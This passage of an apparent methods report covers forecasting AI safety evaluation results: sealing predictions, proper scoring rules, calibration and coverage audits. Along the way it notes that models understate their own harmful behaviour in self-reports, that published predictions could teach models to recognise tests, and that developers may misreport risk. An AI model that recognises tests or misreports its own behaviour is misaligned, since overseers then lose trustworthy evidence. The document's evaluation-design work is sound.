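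Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August 11, 2026, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they were given. Questions about an unreleased AI model usually have no market price to copy, so an AI forecaster may do worse on them than its ForecastBench score suggests.

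AI forecasters remain largely untested on several kinds of question that matter for threat models. Competent ones have not existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts over several years. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. He also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier in 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts disagree that AI is unusually hard to forecast. But a question such as "If the developer removes this safeguard, how often will the next model help with an attack?" is both conditional and about AI progress, so an AI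 forecaster's record on car deliveries is little reason to trust its answer.

### AI systems predicting experiments and themselves

The machine-learning experiments of Bansal and colleagues come closer to an evaluator's task. For each proposed change, the five models predicted the new score from the system's code and current score. This gave 269 usable results. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best R², 0.49, and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Extra reasoning raised its R², which was only 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so random variation in training limits how well any forecaster could have scored.

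All five models underestimated large changes. When the score moved by two standard deviations, the fitted lines put Opus's prediction at about 1.2 and that of Kimi K3, the weakest model, at about 0.5. Scaling every forecast up would be a mistake, because a forecaster who can't tell which changes will be large should make moderate predictions, which will look too cautious whenever a large change occurs.

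An evaluator can check this by starting from the predictions instead of the results. For Opus, the slope of predicted changes against actual changes is 0.61. Dividing the R² of 0.49 by that slope gives the slope of actual changes against predicted changes, about 0.8. So when Opus predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. By that measure its predictions were slightly too bold, and the same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models. An evaluator who worries about sudden jumps should ask for the probability of a jump above a stated size, because a single best guess will usually be too low when a jump occurs.

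*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether models are especially good at predicting their own behavior, using nine evaluations and 12 models or versions of models. In one evaluation, a user disputes a correct answer, and the testers record how often the model abandons it in each academic subject. The model predicts those rates, and Blandfort and Pawar calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 0 means the predictions do not help identify the subjects in which the model gives in most often.

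| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model is asked about itself and sees only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model is asked about itself and sees its own results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model is asked about itself and sees the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model is asked about "capable AI agents in general" and sees the exact test items | 0.28 |
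| Nobody asks the model, and other models' measured rates are averaged | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the noise, so asking the model about itself did not detectably improve the predictions. It did introduce a bias, because models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's report that it would never lie under pressure is therefore very little evidence that it wouldn't.

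The average of other models' rates is a good baseline only when models behave similarly. On an evaluation of whether agents violate policies, where models differed much more, the baseline's correlation was −0.09. Evaluators who want an AI prediction can show the tested model's earlier results to a different model. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted better from the models' earlier results than the models themselves did (0.28 against 0.19).

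### Separate predictions before discussion

Each group should submit its predictions before hearing anyone else's. If the developer's safety lead opens a meeting by guessing 5%, the others may give numbers near 5%, and nobody will learn that the virologist would have said 40%. A disagreement of that size often means the two have different threat models, which the exercise is supposed to test.

Separate forecasts also produce a more accurate average. Suppose *n* forecasters are unbiased, each has an error with variance *v*, and the correlation between any two errors is *c*. The variance of their average error is then *v*(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*). With ten forecasters and no correlation, averaging cuts the variance by 90%. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it by only 45%, and no number of forecasters could cut it by more than half. Ten copies of one AI model are likely to share many errors,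 so an evaluator should not count them as ten forecasters.

AI systems can also copy human forecasts if they can read them, so Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its tournaments.

Discussion is still useful after forecasters have sealed their individual predictions. They can exchange arguments and then seal a second set. Scoring both sets shows whether the discussion made the predictions more accurate or only made everyone agree.

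### What forecasters may see and do

All the groups need the same basic information, including the resolution criteria, the last model's results and the amount of elicitation planned. Chan lists several ways to restrict the rest. The evaluator could describe the new tests only in general terms, describe only some of them, or share fewer of the initial results. If the description is very vague, a forecaster who is right about the model may still mispredict the result because they guessed the details of the setup wrong.

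Whether forecasters may run the model depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Predictions made without access show how well someone can forecast from the threat model and past results alone. A forecaster who uses the model for an hour might learn that it refuses less often than its predecessor. To measure how much that hour helps, the evaluator can collect one sealed prediction before it and another after it.

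Forecasters must not run the test itself before they predict. If they are outsiders, the evaluator can prevent this by keeping the exact tasks secret, limiting the number of queries and logging them. These measures don't work well against a developer, which has its own copy of the model and could build a very similar test from a detailed description. Chan's monitored environment is one solution. Another is for an outside tester to write the final tasks after the predictions are sealed, within categories that the resolution criteria describe. Chan expects the temptation to cheat to be strongest when a regulator runs the exercise, and weaker when a company runs it to learn about its own model.

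After a team has run a test, someone who hasn't seen the results can still make an outcome-blinded prediction, meaning one fixed before its author knew the outcome. This requires a record of who had access to the results, because the prediction's date alone can't show that its author hadn't seen them.

AI forecasters need stricter rules. An AI system may find the answer through web search or have seen it in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that AI matches superforecasters when those claims rest on questions already resolved, partly because many of the studies report that information leaked. The evaluator should also record the model version, the prompt and the number of answers requested. Otherwise someone could ask for 50 forecasts and submit the one they liked.

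### Ways to seal a prediction

The common ways of sealing a prediction prove different things, but none proves that the forecaster had not already seen the result.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party registry, such as OSF | An outside organization received this text on this date | Whether the forecaster has other registrations that are still private |
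| Published cryptographic hash | The file revealed later is identical to the one sealed | When the forecaster made it, unless someone independent dated the hash, and how many other hashes there are |
| Time-stamped code repository | The order in which the owner recorded predictions, test code and results | Whether the owner changed the dates or rewrote the history, unless outsiders kept copies |
| Sealed deposit with an auditor | The auditor held the predictions before the test and could count and compare them | Whether the auditor is honest and independent, which the public can't check |

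A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into a hash of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A forecaster can publish the hash, keep the file secret during the test, and release the file afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one.

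A hash doesn't keep a prediction secret if the file's contents are easy to guess. If the file contains only a whole-number percentage, an outsider can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. The forecaster then has to reveal the string along with the prediction so that others can check the hash.

A more serious weakness is that a forecaster can seal contradictory predictions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A dishonest forecaster could seal every set, wait for the results, and reveal only the correct one. The hash would match and the date would be genuine. To prevent this, an organizer can verify forecasters' identities, accept one hash from each, and publish the full list before testing begins. Any forecaster who never reveals a sealed prediction should get the worst possible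 score, or people will reveal only their successes. An auditor who reads the files in advance can also catch contradictions.

PRML is an open-source format for AI evaluations that its developer describes in a funding pitch on Manifund, a site where people donate to projects. Before running a test, the user writes nine details about it into a file. Software computes a SHA-256 hash of the file, an independent authority attaches a timestamp, and the user can add the hash to a public log called Rekor. After the test, anyone can run a program that returns "pass," "fail" or "tampered."

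The developer claims only that PRML proves the pass mark came first, not that the result is correct. PRML also can't yet link the sealed file to evidence from the run it describes. A company could run a test privately, choose a pass mark just below the score, seal it, and run the test again in public.

Few evaluators use anything like this. PRML's developer, who has a product to promote, read 29 case studies from a Singapore program that asks participants to publish their pass marks, and could work out the rule for passing in only three. The developer also reports an assurance firm's objection that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. The objection is reasonable, because clients who trust the firm may not need a hash.

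Howe recorded each rule in a public code repository before the training runs that tested it, and acknowledges that no third party held the registration. For predictions that could affect a release, it would be safer to deposit the full text with an auditor and publish its hash. The auditor could then check for duplicates, and the public could check that the text the auditor later releases matches the published hash.

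### Rules for amendments

Forecasters sometimes have good reasons to change a sealed prediction. The developer may announce a new safeguard, or someone may notice that a question is ambiguous. Williams and colleagues amended the registration of their GPT-5.4 forecasts, for example. A few rules keep amendments from becoming a way to rewrite failures:

- The original stays in the record. The forecaster adds a dated version that states what changed, why, and what results he or she had seen by then.
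- Amendments close before the first result reaches anyone in contact with the forecasters.
- Judges score both versions, so that readers can see how much the late information helped.
- A decision to void a question after a broken test applies to every forecaster.
- After the deadline, forecasters can explain an error but cannot change their score.

Howe's study shows why the original measure should stay visible. One registered comparison tested whether the internal component ranked the runs by timing better than training loss, a standard measure of a model's errors. The two ranked the runs equally well, but the component gave a median warning of 975 steps, while the loss gave 50. Howe reported the failed comparison and then argued that warning time should have counted too. The argument is sensible, but readers can give it less weight because they know Howe made it after seeing the data.

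PRML's funding page originally defined success as another organization building PRML into its software by December 1, 2026. The developer later moved the deadline to February 1, 2027, added other ways to succeed, and posted a correction describing both changes. Without the correction, a donor could not have known that the new test is easier to pass.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Conditional questions can handle a forecast that prompts a new safeguard. If the developer retrains the model, the evaluator can also keep a copy from before the change and score the prediction on that copy. A red-teamer who correctly predicted that an agent would delete users' files then gets credit even if the final model never deletes anything. The evaluator needs a new question for the retrained model, such as whether the fix will cut deletions by at least 90%.

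Sealing a prediction until after the test keeps it from changing the outcome, but if the prediction describes a dangerous fault, sealing it also delays a warning to the developer, which is worse. Forecasters should never have to give up their score to warn someone. The rules can let an auditor open a prediction early, record who read it and when, and pass it to the developer, while keeping the frozen copy so that the prediction can still be scored fairly.

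Predictions can also change a model by entering its training data. A developer that collects text from the web might pick up a published list of expected failures and descriptions of the tests for them. The model could then learn to recognize those tests or imitate the listed failures. Blandfort and Pawar found a related effect when they trained four models on records of the models' own measured behavior. The models learned some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed their behavior, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before this training.

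A published hash avoids this risk because it reveals nothing about the text. The forecaster can release the file once the developer has finished training and testing the model. Later models may still be trained on the released text, so anyone who plans to reuse a test should keep its exact tasks private and add a unique marker string to the text so that developers can filter it out. Agents with web access could find a published prediction during the test, so predictions for those tests should stay offline until the last run is complete.

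## Scoring the predictions

Judges need a rule that turns each prediction and its outcome into a number. They should put the rule in the sealed record along with the questions, because a developer who picks the rule after seeing the results can choose whichever reasonable rule makes its own predictions look best. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

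### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that gave forecasters no incentive to misstate their probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

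Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The score he or she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so stating any probability other than the one they believe makes the expected score worse. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can always get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer gives a worse expected score.

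Some obvious rules fail this test, such as making the penalty the absolute difference between p and y. Under that rule, someone who believed the chance was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so anyone who thought a harm was less likely than not would report it as impossible.

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that turn out right, gives nobody a reason to lie, but it treats forecasts of 1% and 49% the same because both count as "no". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept it only as a sanity check. In the licensing example Chan describes, the regulator asks for yes-or-no answers, so a developer who thinks a dangerous result is nearly impossible and one who thinks it is slightly less than 50% likely would both answer "no". The regulator could tell them apart by asking for probabilities.

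The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. The penalty is −ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what happened), measured in units called nats. Saying 20% costs 0.22 nats if the event doesn't happen and 1.61 if it does. A forecaster who states p when the true chance is q pays, on average, an extra

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero only when p equals q.

Under this rule, someone who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. To avoid this, the organizers of FluSight, a US flu-forecasting challenge, capped the penalty at 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the capped score is no longer proper. With the cap, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1-in-10,000 chance expects a penalty of about 0.00102 for saying so and 0.00100 for calling it impossible. This small difference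 encourages forecasters to dismiss the very unlikely events that a threat model for catastrophes is about. It is safer to leave the penalty uncapped and reject forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

### Why the choice matters for rare harms

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize errors about rare events very differently. The table gives the average extra penalty for forecasting the wrong probability instead of the true one.

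| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 nats |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 nats |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.000000008 | 0.00014 nats |

A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% has underestimated a danger tenfold. The Brier score penalizes a 40% forecast of heads on a coin flip more than 120 times as heavily as that mistake, while the logarithmic score penalizes it only about one and a half times as heavily.

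The tiny Brier penalty causes trouble when judges average scores across different kinds of questions. It would matter less if every question were about a rare event, because all the penalties would be small. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some insight into the coin flips, scoring 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, averages about 0.10 and looks better. An evaluator who used that average to pick a forecaster for catastrophic risks would pick the wrong one.

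The logarithmic score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. As the last row of the table shows, underestimating a 1-in-10,000 risk tenfold adds very little to the average penalty under either rule. Judges can at least score the rare-event questions separately, so that the common ones don't dominate the result.

A similar problem affects forecasts of how large a harm will be. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score while differing about the extremes. A forecaster who describes ordinary incidents very well but is badly wrong about the worst ones could therefore have almost the same expected score as one who is right about both.

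Labeling errors, whether by people or models, also matter more when harms are rare. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader mislabels 2% of the conversations with the behavior and 2% of those without it. The grader will flag about 2.1% of conversations, and nearly all the flags will be false. A forecaster who predicts the true rate of 0.1% will score worse than one who predicts 2.1%. Paleka and colleagues show more generally that, with such errors, forecasters can score better by keeping their probabilities away from 0% and 100%. Forecasters should know the grader's error rate before they answer, and judges should check a sample of its labels by hand.

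### Scoring a rate: harassment by GPT-5.4

Many predictions about misbehavior are rates, such as the number of abusive replies per 100,000. A judge can score a rate by treating each reply as a separate yes-or-no question and averaging the logarithmic score over all of them. If K of N replies show the behavior and the forecast rate is p, the average penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N.

Statisticians call this the binomial negative log-likelihood per trial. Williams and colleagues chose it for the registered tests of their GPT-5.4 forecasts, partly because it matches how they sampled conversations.

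One of their categories was harassment. They forecast 36.5 cases per 100,000 of the model's turns in conversation. The baseline forecast, which was simply the previous model's rate, was 56.0, and they later observed 63.4. For rare behavior, a good approximation of the extra penalty per 100,000 turns is r ln(r/p) − r + p, where r is the observed rate and p the forecast, both per 100,000:

- Forecast: 63.4 × ln(63.4/36.5) − 63.4 + 36.5 ≈ 8.1 nats
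- Baseline: 63.4 × ln(63.4/56.0) − 63.4 + 56.0 ≈ 0.5 nats

The forecast was therefore worse than the baseline by about 7.6 nats per 100,000 turns, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ per turn.

The difference per turn is small, but over 100,000 turns, the observed number of cases was about 2,000 times as probable under the baseline as under the forecast. That figure assumes that turns are independent and that the true rate is constant, and neither is quite true. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions during deployment may explain some of this. So a single two-week sample can make a forecast look better or worse than it is.

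For extremism, which was much rarer, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.3 cases per 100,000 turns and observed 4.6. By the same formula, the penalty for this error is about 2.5 nats per 100,000 turns. The penalty for harassment is about three times as large, even though that forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 3.5 for extremism. Harassment was almost 14 times as common, so its forecast missed many more cases.

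Categories with larger gaps between forecast and baseline have more influence on an average across categories. Fabricating facts was the most common of the 20 behaviors, and its gap was over 70 times as large as the gap for extremism. A team could improve its average more by forecasting fabricated facts slightly better than by halving its error on extremism.

Outside their registered tests, Williams and colleagues mostly used the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. This error was 1.7 for the harassment forecast, 1.1 for the harassment baseline and 3.5 for the extremism forecast. The measure is easy to understand and gives rare behaviors as much weight as common ones, but it has drawbacks.

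The error is undefined when one of the rates is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this by using Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K/N, the number of cases divided by the number of turns, with (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero cases in 10,000 turns then counts as a rate of 5 per 100,000. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 would look four times too high, even though a model with that rate would produce no cases in 10,000 turns about 14% of the time. With so few expected cases, the error may be mostly due to chance.

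An uncertain forecaster's best answer also depends on the measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new safeguard is equally likely to work, leaving 1 incident per 100,000 turns, or fail, leaving 100. Under the binomial rule, the best single answer is the average, 50.5. Under the multiplicative error, it is 10, which will be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Forecasters need to know which measure the judges will use. Otherwise, two forecasters with the same beliefs may give different answers, and the judges may think they disagree about the safeguard.

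### Weighting by severity

A judge who thinks extremism matters more than harassment can multiply the extremism penalty by a larger number. With a weight of ten, the penalty for the extremism error would be about 25 nats per 100,000 turns, three times the penalty for the harassment error. The score remains proper as long as the judge fixes the weights before testing. Choosing the weights is a moral judgment, because someone has to decide how many abusive messages are as bad as one piece of terrorist propaganda. Developers should also publish the unweighted score for each category, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

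Weights that depend on the results can create bad incentives. If the judge divides each penalty by the observed rate so that common and rare behaviors count equally, the forecaster who was unsure about the safeguard would do best by giving an optimistic answer of about 2 per 100,000, because errors would be penalized very little whenever the rate turned out high. Dividing by the previous model's rate avoids this problem because everyone knows that rate in advance. GPT-5.4's predecessor had rates of 56.0 for harassment and 0.9 for extremism, so the penalty for the extremism error would be about 19 times the penalty for the harassment error.

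A more extreme version of the same mistake is to score only the harms that occurred. After an accident, people tend to look up who predicted it. But if only the harms that occurred count, forecasters get the best score by giving every harm a 100% chance, so judges also have to score the predicted harms that never happened.

### Scoring a range

A single rate doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Judges can ask for quantiles instead. A forecaster who puts the 90th percentile at 60 cases per 100,000 believes there is a 90% chance that the rate will be no higher than 60. If the forecaster states x for the quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, the quantile score is

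τ(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if it is not.

If a forecaster gives 60 as the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 × 3.4, or about 3.1, for an outcome of 63.4 and 0.1 × 20, or 2, for an outcome of 40. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating their true 90th percentile.

A range between two quantiles can be scored with the interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Suppose one forecaster gives 30 to 60 and another gives 20 to 80. If the outcome is 50, they score 30 and 60. If it is 63.4, the narrow range misses by 3.4, so they score 64 and 60. A forecaster can't consistently win by giving ranges that are uselessly wide or so narrow that they usually miss.

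Interval scores and logarithmic scores can disagree when all the forecasts are far from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of how many hospital beds a region will need. The first is centered on 60 with a wide spread, and the second on 80 with a narrower one. The region needs 190. The first forecast gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gives slightly more probability to 190. The second gets the better weighted interval score, which combines several ranges, with 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (corrected values from Bracher, Ray and colleagues, *Correction* (2022)). A hospital would have been better prepared with the second forecast. An AI developer deciding how many people should handle incident reports has the same reason to care how far a forecast is from the outcome. An evaluator checking whether a threat model allowed for an extreme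 outcome at all should care more about the logarithmic score.

Large quantities also tend to dominate an average of interval scores, and epidemiologists disagree about whether this is a fault. Bracher and colleagues have defended it because places with many cases matter most for public health. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, reply that such scores are a poor measure of whether a forecaster can spot an outbreak while case numbers are still low. They propose taking logarithms of the forecasts and the outcomes before scoring. The resulting score roughly measures relative error and remains proper. On European COVID-19 forecasts, this changed the rankings, and failing to predict the start of an upswing was penalized more heavily. The argument for taking logarithms is even stronger for AI misbehavior, because the most common faults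 are often the least serious and an early rise in a rare one may be the most useful thing to predict.

### Calibration, resolution and skill

An average score doesn't show why a forecaster did badly. One possible reason is poor calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. To check calibration, judges group forecasts by stated probability and plot the share of events that happened in each group against that probability. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, events given a 20% probability happen 20% of the time, and the points lie on a diagonal line.

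*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. A language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates implied about 54 solutions, but it solved 9.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
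| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80% or more | 9 | about 83% | 33.3% |

Every group is far below the diagonal. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time. But it solved a larger share of the problems it was more confident about. For a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there was about a 71% chance that the model had given the solved one the higher probability.

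Judges can separate these two facts by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall frequency, and it depends only on the questions. For the four groups above, the calculation is 0.265 − 0.009 + 0.093 = 0.349. The difference from 0.351 comes from treating all the forecasts in a group as identical.

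Miscalibration accounts for about three-quarters of this model's score, and it is often easier to correct than poor resolution. A safety team could still use the model's ranking to decide which problems to try first, and could lower the model's probabilities based on past results. A forecaster with good calibration but no resolution would tell the team only the average danger, not where to look.

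Good calibration alone is therefore a poor goal. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favorites win (one of the five) rather than 10%, but has a better average Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. Similarly, a red-teamer who gives the same small probability to each of 100 possible failures won't help anyone decide what to test.

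Scores also need a baseline, since some sets of questions are much easier than others. A common measure of skill is 1 − S/B, where S is the forecaster's average score and B is the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. In the mathematics example, skill is −0.4 against a baseline of always predicting 50%, and −2.8 against a baseline of always predicting 10.3%, the share of problems the model solved. The second comparison is unfair because nobody knew that share beforehand. For AI evaluations, the previous model's result is usually a better baseline because it is hard to beat and available in advance.

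### How little 20 questions can show

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 20 independent events. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about 16 will happen on average, but chance will put the number anywhere from 13 to 19 about 96% of the time. If the forecaster is badly overconfident and such events happen only 60% of the time, there is still a 42% chance that at least 13 will happen. With 20 questions, judges will often fail to tell the calibrated forecaster from the overconfident one.

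In practice, forecasters give different questions different probabilities. If the 20 questions fall evenly into five groups by probability, each point on the calibration curve depends on four events. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two or fewer of the four events in the 80% group happen about 18% of the time, though two out of four would look like a serious error on the graph.

Suppose a forecaster gives events an 80% chance, but they happen only 70% of the time. Judges would need about 140 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. Forecasts of rare harms are even harder to check. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 1% chance and none happens, the result fits the forecast well. But if each event's true chance were 10%, there would still be a 12% chance that none happened. To rule out a true chance of 2%, judges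 would need to see about 150 such events fail to happen.

Few exercises reach these numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses. In a study of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues ranked forecasters by a quantile score on 12 questions. They then picked out the 15 most accurate, a cutoff they acknowledged was arbitrary.

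These calculations also assume that outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of questions about one model. Training that makes a model much better at long tasks may raise its results above expectations on hacking, research and persuasion at once, and testers who configure its tools badly may lower all three. In the mathematics study, five of the nine successes came from two arguments, each of which solved a group of linked problems.

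If a forecaster's errors on n questions have an average correlation of c, the questions give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions about one model count as about three independent questions, and 1,000 count as fewer than four. But 20 questions about each of five models would count as about 15 if errors on different models were uncorrelated. An evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a forecaster should therefore add models before adding questions.

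Errors shared across categories also affect statistical tests. To check whether their forecasts beat a baseline by more than chance, Williams and colleagues took the difference in score for each of nine categories. They then reversed the signs of those differences in all 512 possible combinations and counted how many gave an average at least as favorable as the real one. This method is exact if each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. If one fault in the simulation made several categories come out too low, the test would overstate the evidence.

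Correlated questions can also reward gambling. Suppose all 20 questions depend on whether a new training method works, which has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes that the method works and gives 95% to every answer that follows from it. The gambler scores 0.0025 if it works and 0.9025 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.45, which is much worse than 0.25. But in a single contest, the gambler still has a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning instead of accuracy. Evaluators should be wary of giving prizes, or a role in release decisions, to whoever comes first in a single exercise. They can average scores over several models instead.

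### Punishing underestimates more heavily

Underestimating a dangerous ability usually does more harm than overestimating it, but ordinary proper scores do not reflect this. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 10% adds an average of 0.071 nats to the log-score penalty compared with a forecast of 1%, while a forecast of 0.1% adds only 0.014. A regulator may want to penalize the underestimate more, but doing so would create the incentive to exaggerate that Chan warns about.

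The incentive to overstate the risk can be very strong. Suppose the regulator multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the harm occurs. A forecaster who believes the chance is q then does best by stating 10q/(10q + 1 − q), which is 53% for someone who believes 10% and 9% for someone who believes 1%. If every forecaster did this calculation, the regulator could reverse it and recover their real beliefs. But some people will answer honestly, so the regulator won't know whether a stated 53% is an honest forecast or an inflated 10%.

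It is better to keep the score proper and account for the unequal harms of the two errors in the decision. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 49 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should then delay the release whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 50, or 2%. An honest forecast of 5% leads to a delay, although the forecaster thinks the model is probably safe. If the forecaster believes the chance is 1% but reports 9% out of caution, the regulator will delay a model that it should have released, because the forecast and the threshold both allow for the same extra harm.

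A regulator can still penalize underestimates more heavily without rewarding exaggeration by building the score around the 2% threshold. The penalty could be 0.98 for stating less than 2% when the harm occurs, 0.02 for stating more than 2% when it doesn't, and zero otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% then expects a penalty of 0.0098 for staying below the threshold and 0.0198 for exaggerating to go above it. Waghmare and Ziegel describe research on adapting proper scores in this way to reflect how serious different errors are. This simple version gives 3% and 90% the same score, so judges should use it alongside the Brier or logarithmic score.

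For rates, the regulator can ask for a high quantile. The quantile score for a 90th percentile penalizes each unit of underestimation nine times as heavily as a unit of overestimation, and forecasters still do best by reporting their true 90th percentile. If the regulator applied the same nine-to-one penalty to a "best estimate", strategic forecasters would still report their 90th percentile, and readers would mistake it for the middle of the forecasters' range.

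No scoring rule keeps a forecaster honest if something else matters more to them than the score. A developer that believes the chance of danger is 5%, and knows that the regulator will block any release above 2%, may report 1.9%. Under the logarithmic score, that lie worsens the developer's score by an average of 0.018 nats, while a blocked release could cost the company billions of dollars. The regulator should take the probability for its decision from forecasters who don't profit from the release, and use the developer's own scores to judge how much to trust its other claims.

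## Counting what nobody predicted and diagnosing the misses

A developer's score covers only the questions on the list, so it doesn't change if a released model does something dangerous that no question named. Barnett and Thiergart expect such gaps to grow as models become more powerful. Their example is a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that human experts miss.

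### Coverage and vague lists

Coverage is the share of observed harmful behaviors that the threat model had listed beforehand. If testers and users report ten kinds of harmful behavior and seven were on the list, coverage is 70%. Williams and colleagues do a similar check after release, looking for any important class of misbehavior that was missing from their frozen list.

A developer that stops looking after finding seven listed behaviors can report 100% coverage, so it should also publish how much searching it did. Coverage also counts a rude reply and a break-in equally, so readers need to see the unlisted behaviors themselves, with the most serious first.

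Someone can also get perfect coverage by being vague. "The model may act in unintended ways" covers every future incident but helps nobody prepare. To prevent this, an earlier statement should count as specific only if it names who acts, what they do and under what conditions, precisely enough that a stranger could have used it to write a question with resolution criteria. A statement that names only the actor and the kind of harm gets a lower grade, "general", and anything vaguer doesn't count.

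The people who wrote the list shouldn't do the grading, since they know what they meant and will tend to read it into the text. At least two outside judges should grade each behavior separately, using a description of the incident written by someone who hadn't looked at the list. The organizer can also mix in decoys, plausible behaviors that never happened. If the judges find eight of ten real behaviors on the list but also seven of ten decoys, the list barely distinguished real behaviors from decoys. Asking for a probability with each listed behavior helps too, because a forecaster who lists everything loses points for the predictions that fail.

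### The rarest behavior an audit can find

Finding no unlisted behaviors could mean that none exist or that the sample was too small to contain them. Williams and colleagues addressed this in their third registered hypothesis for GPT-5.4 by predicting that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT conversations at or above a stated rate. Their audit found none, but what that result means depends on how they chose the rate.

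They planned to sample N replies and assumed that the audit would find any new type that appeared at least m times. They also assumed that there were at most M new types, and they accepted a total chance α of missing one that was common enough to matter. Dividing that chance equally among the types gives each a budget of α/M. The detectable rate θ is then the smallest rate for which

Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < m] ≤ α/M.

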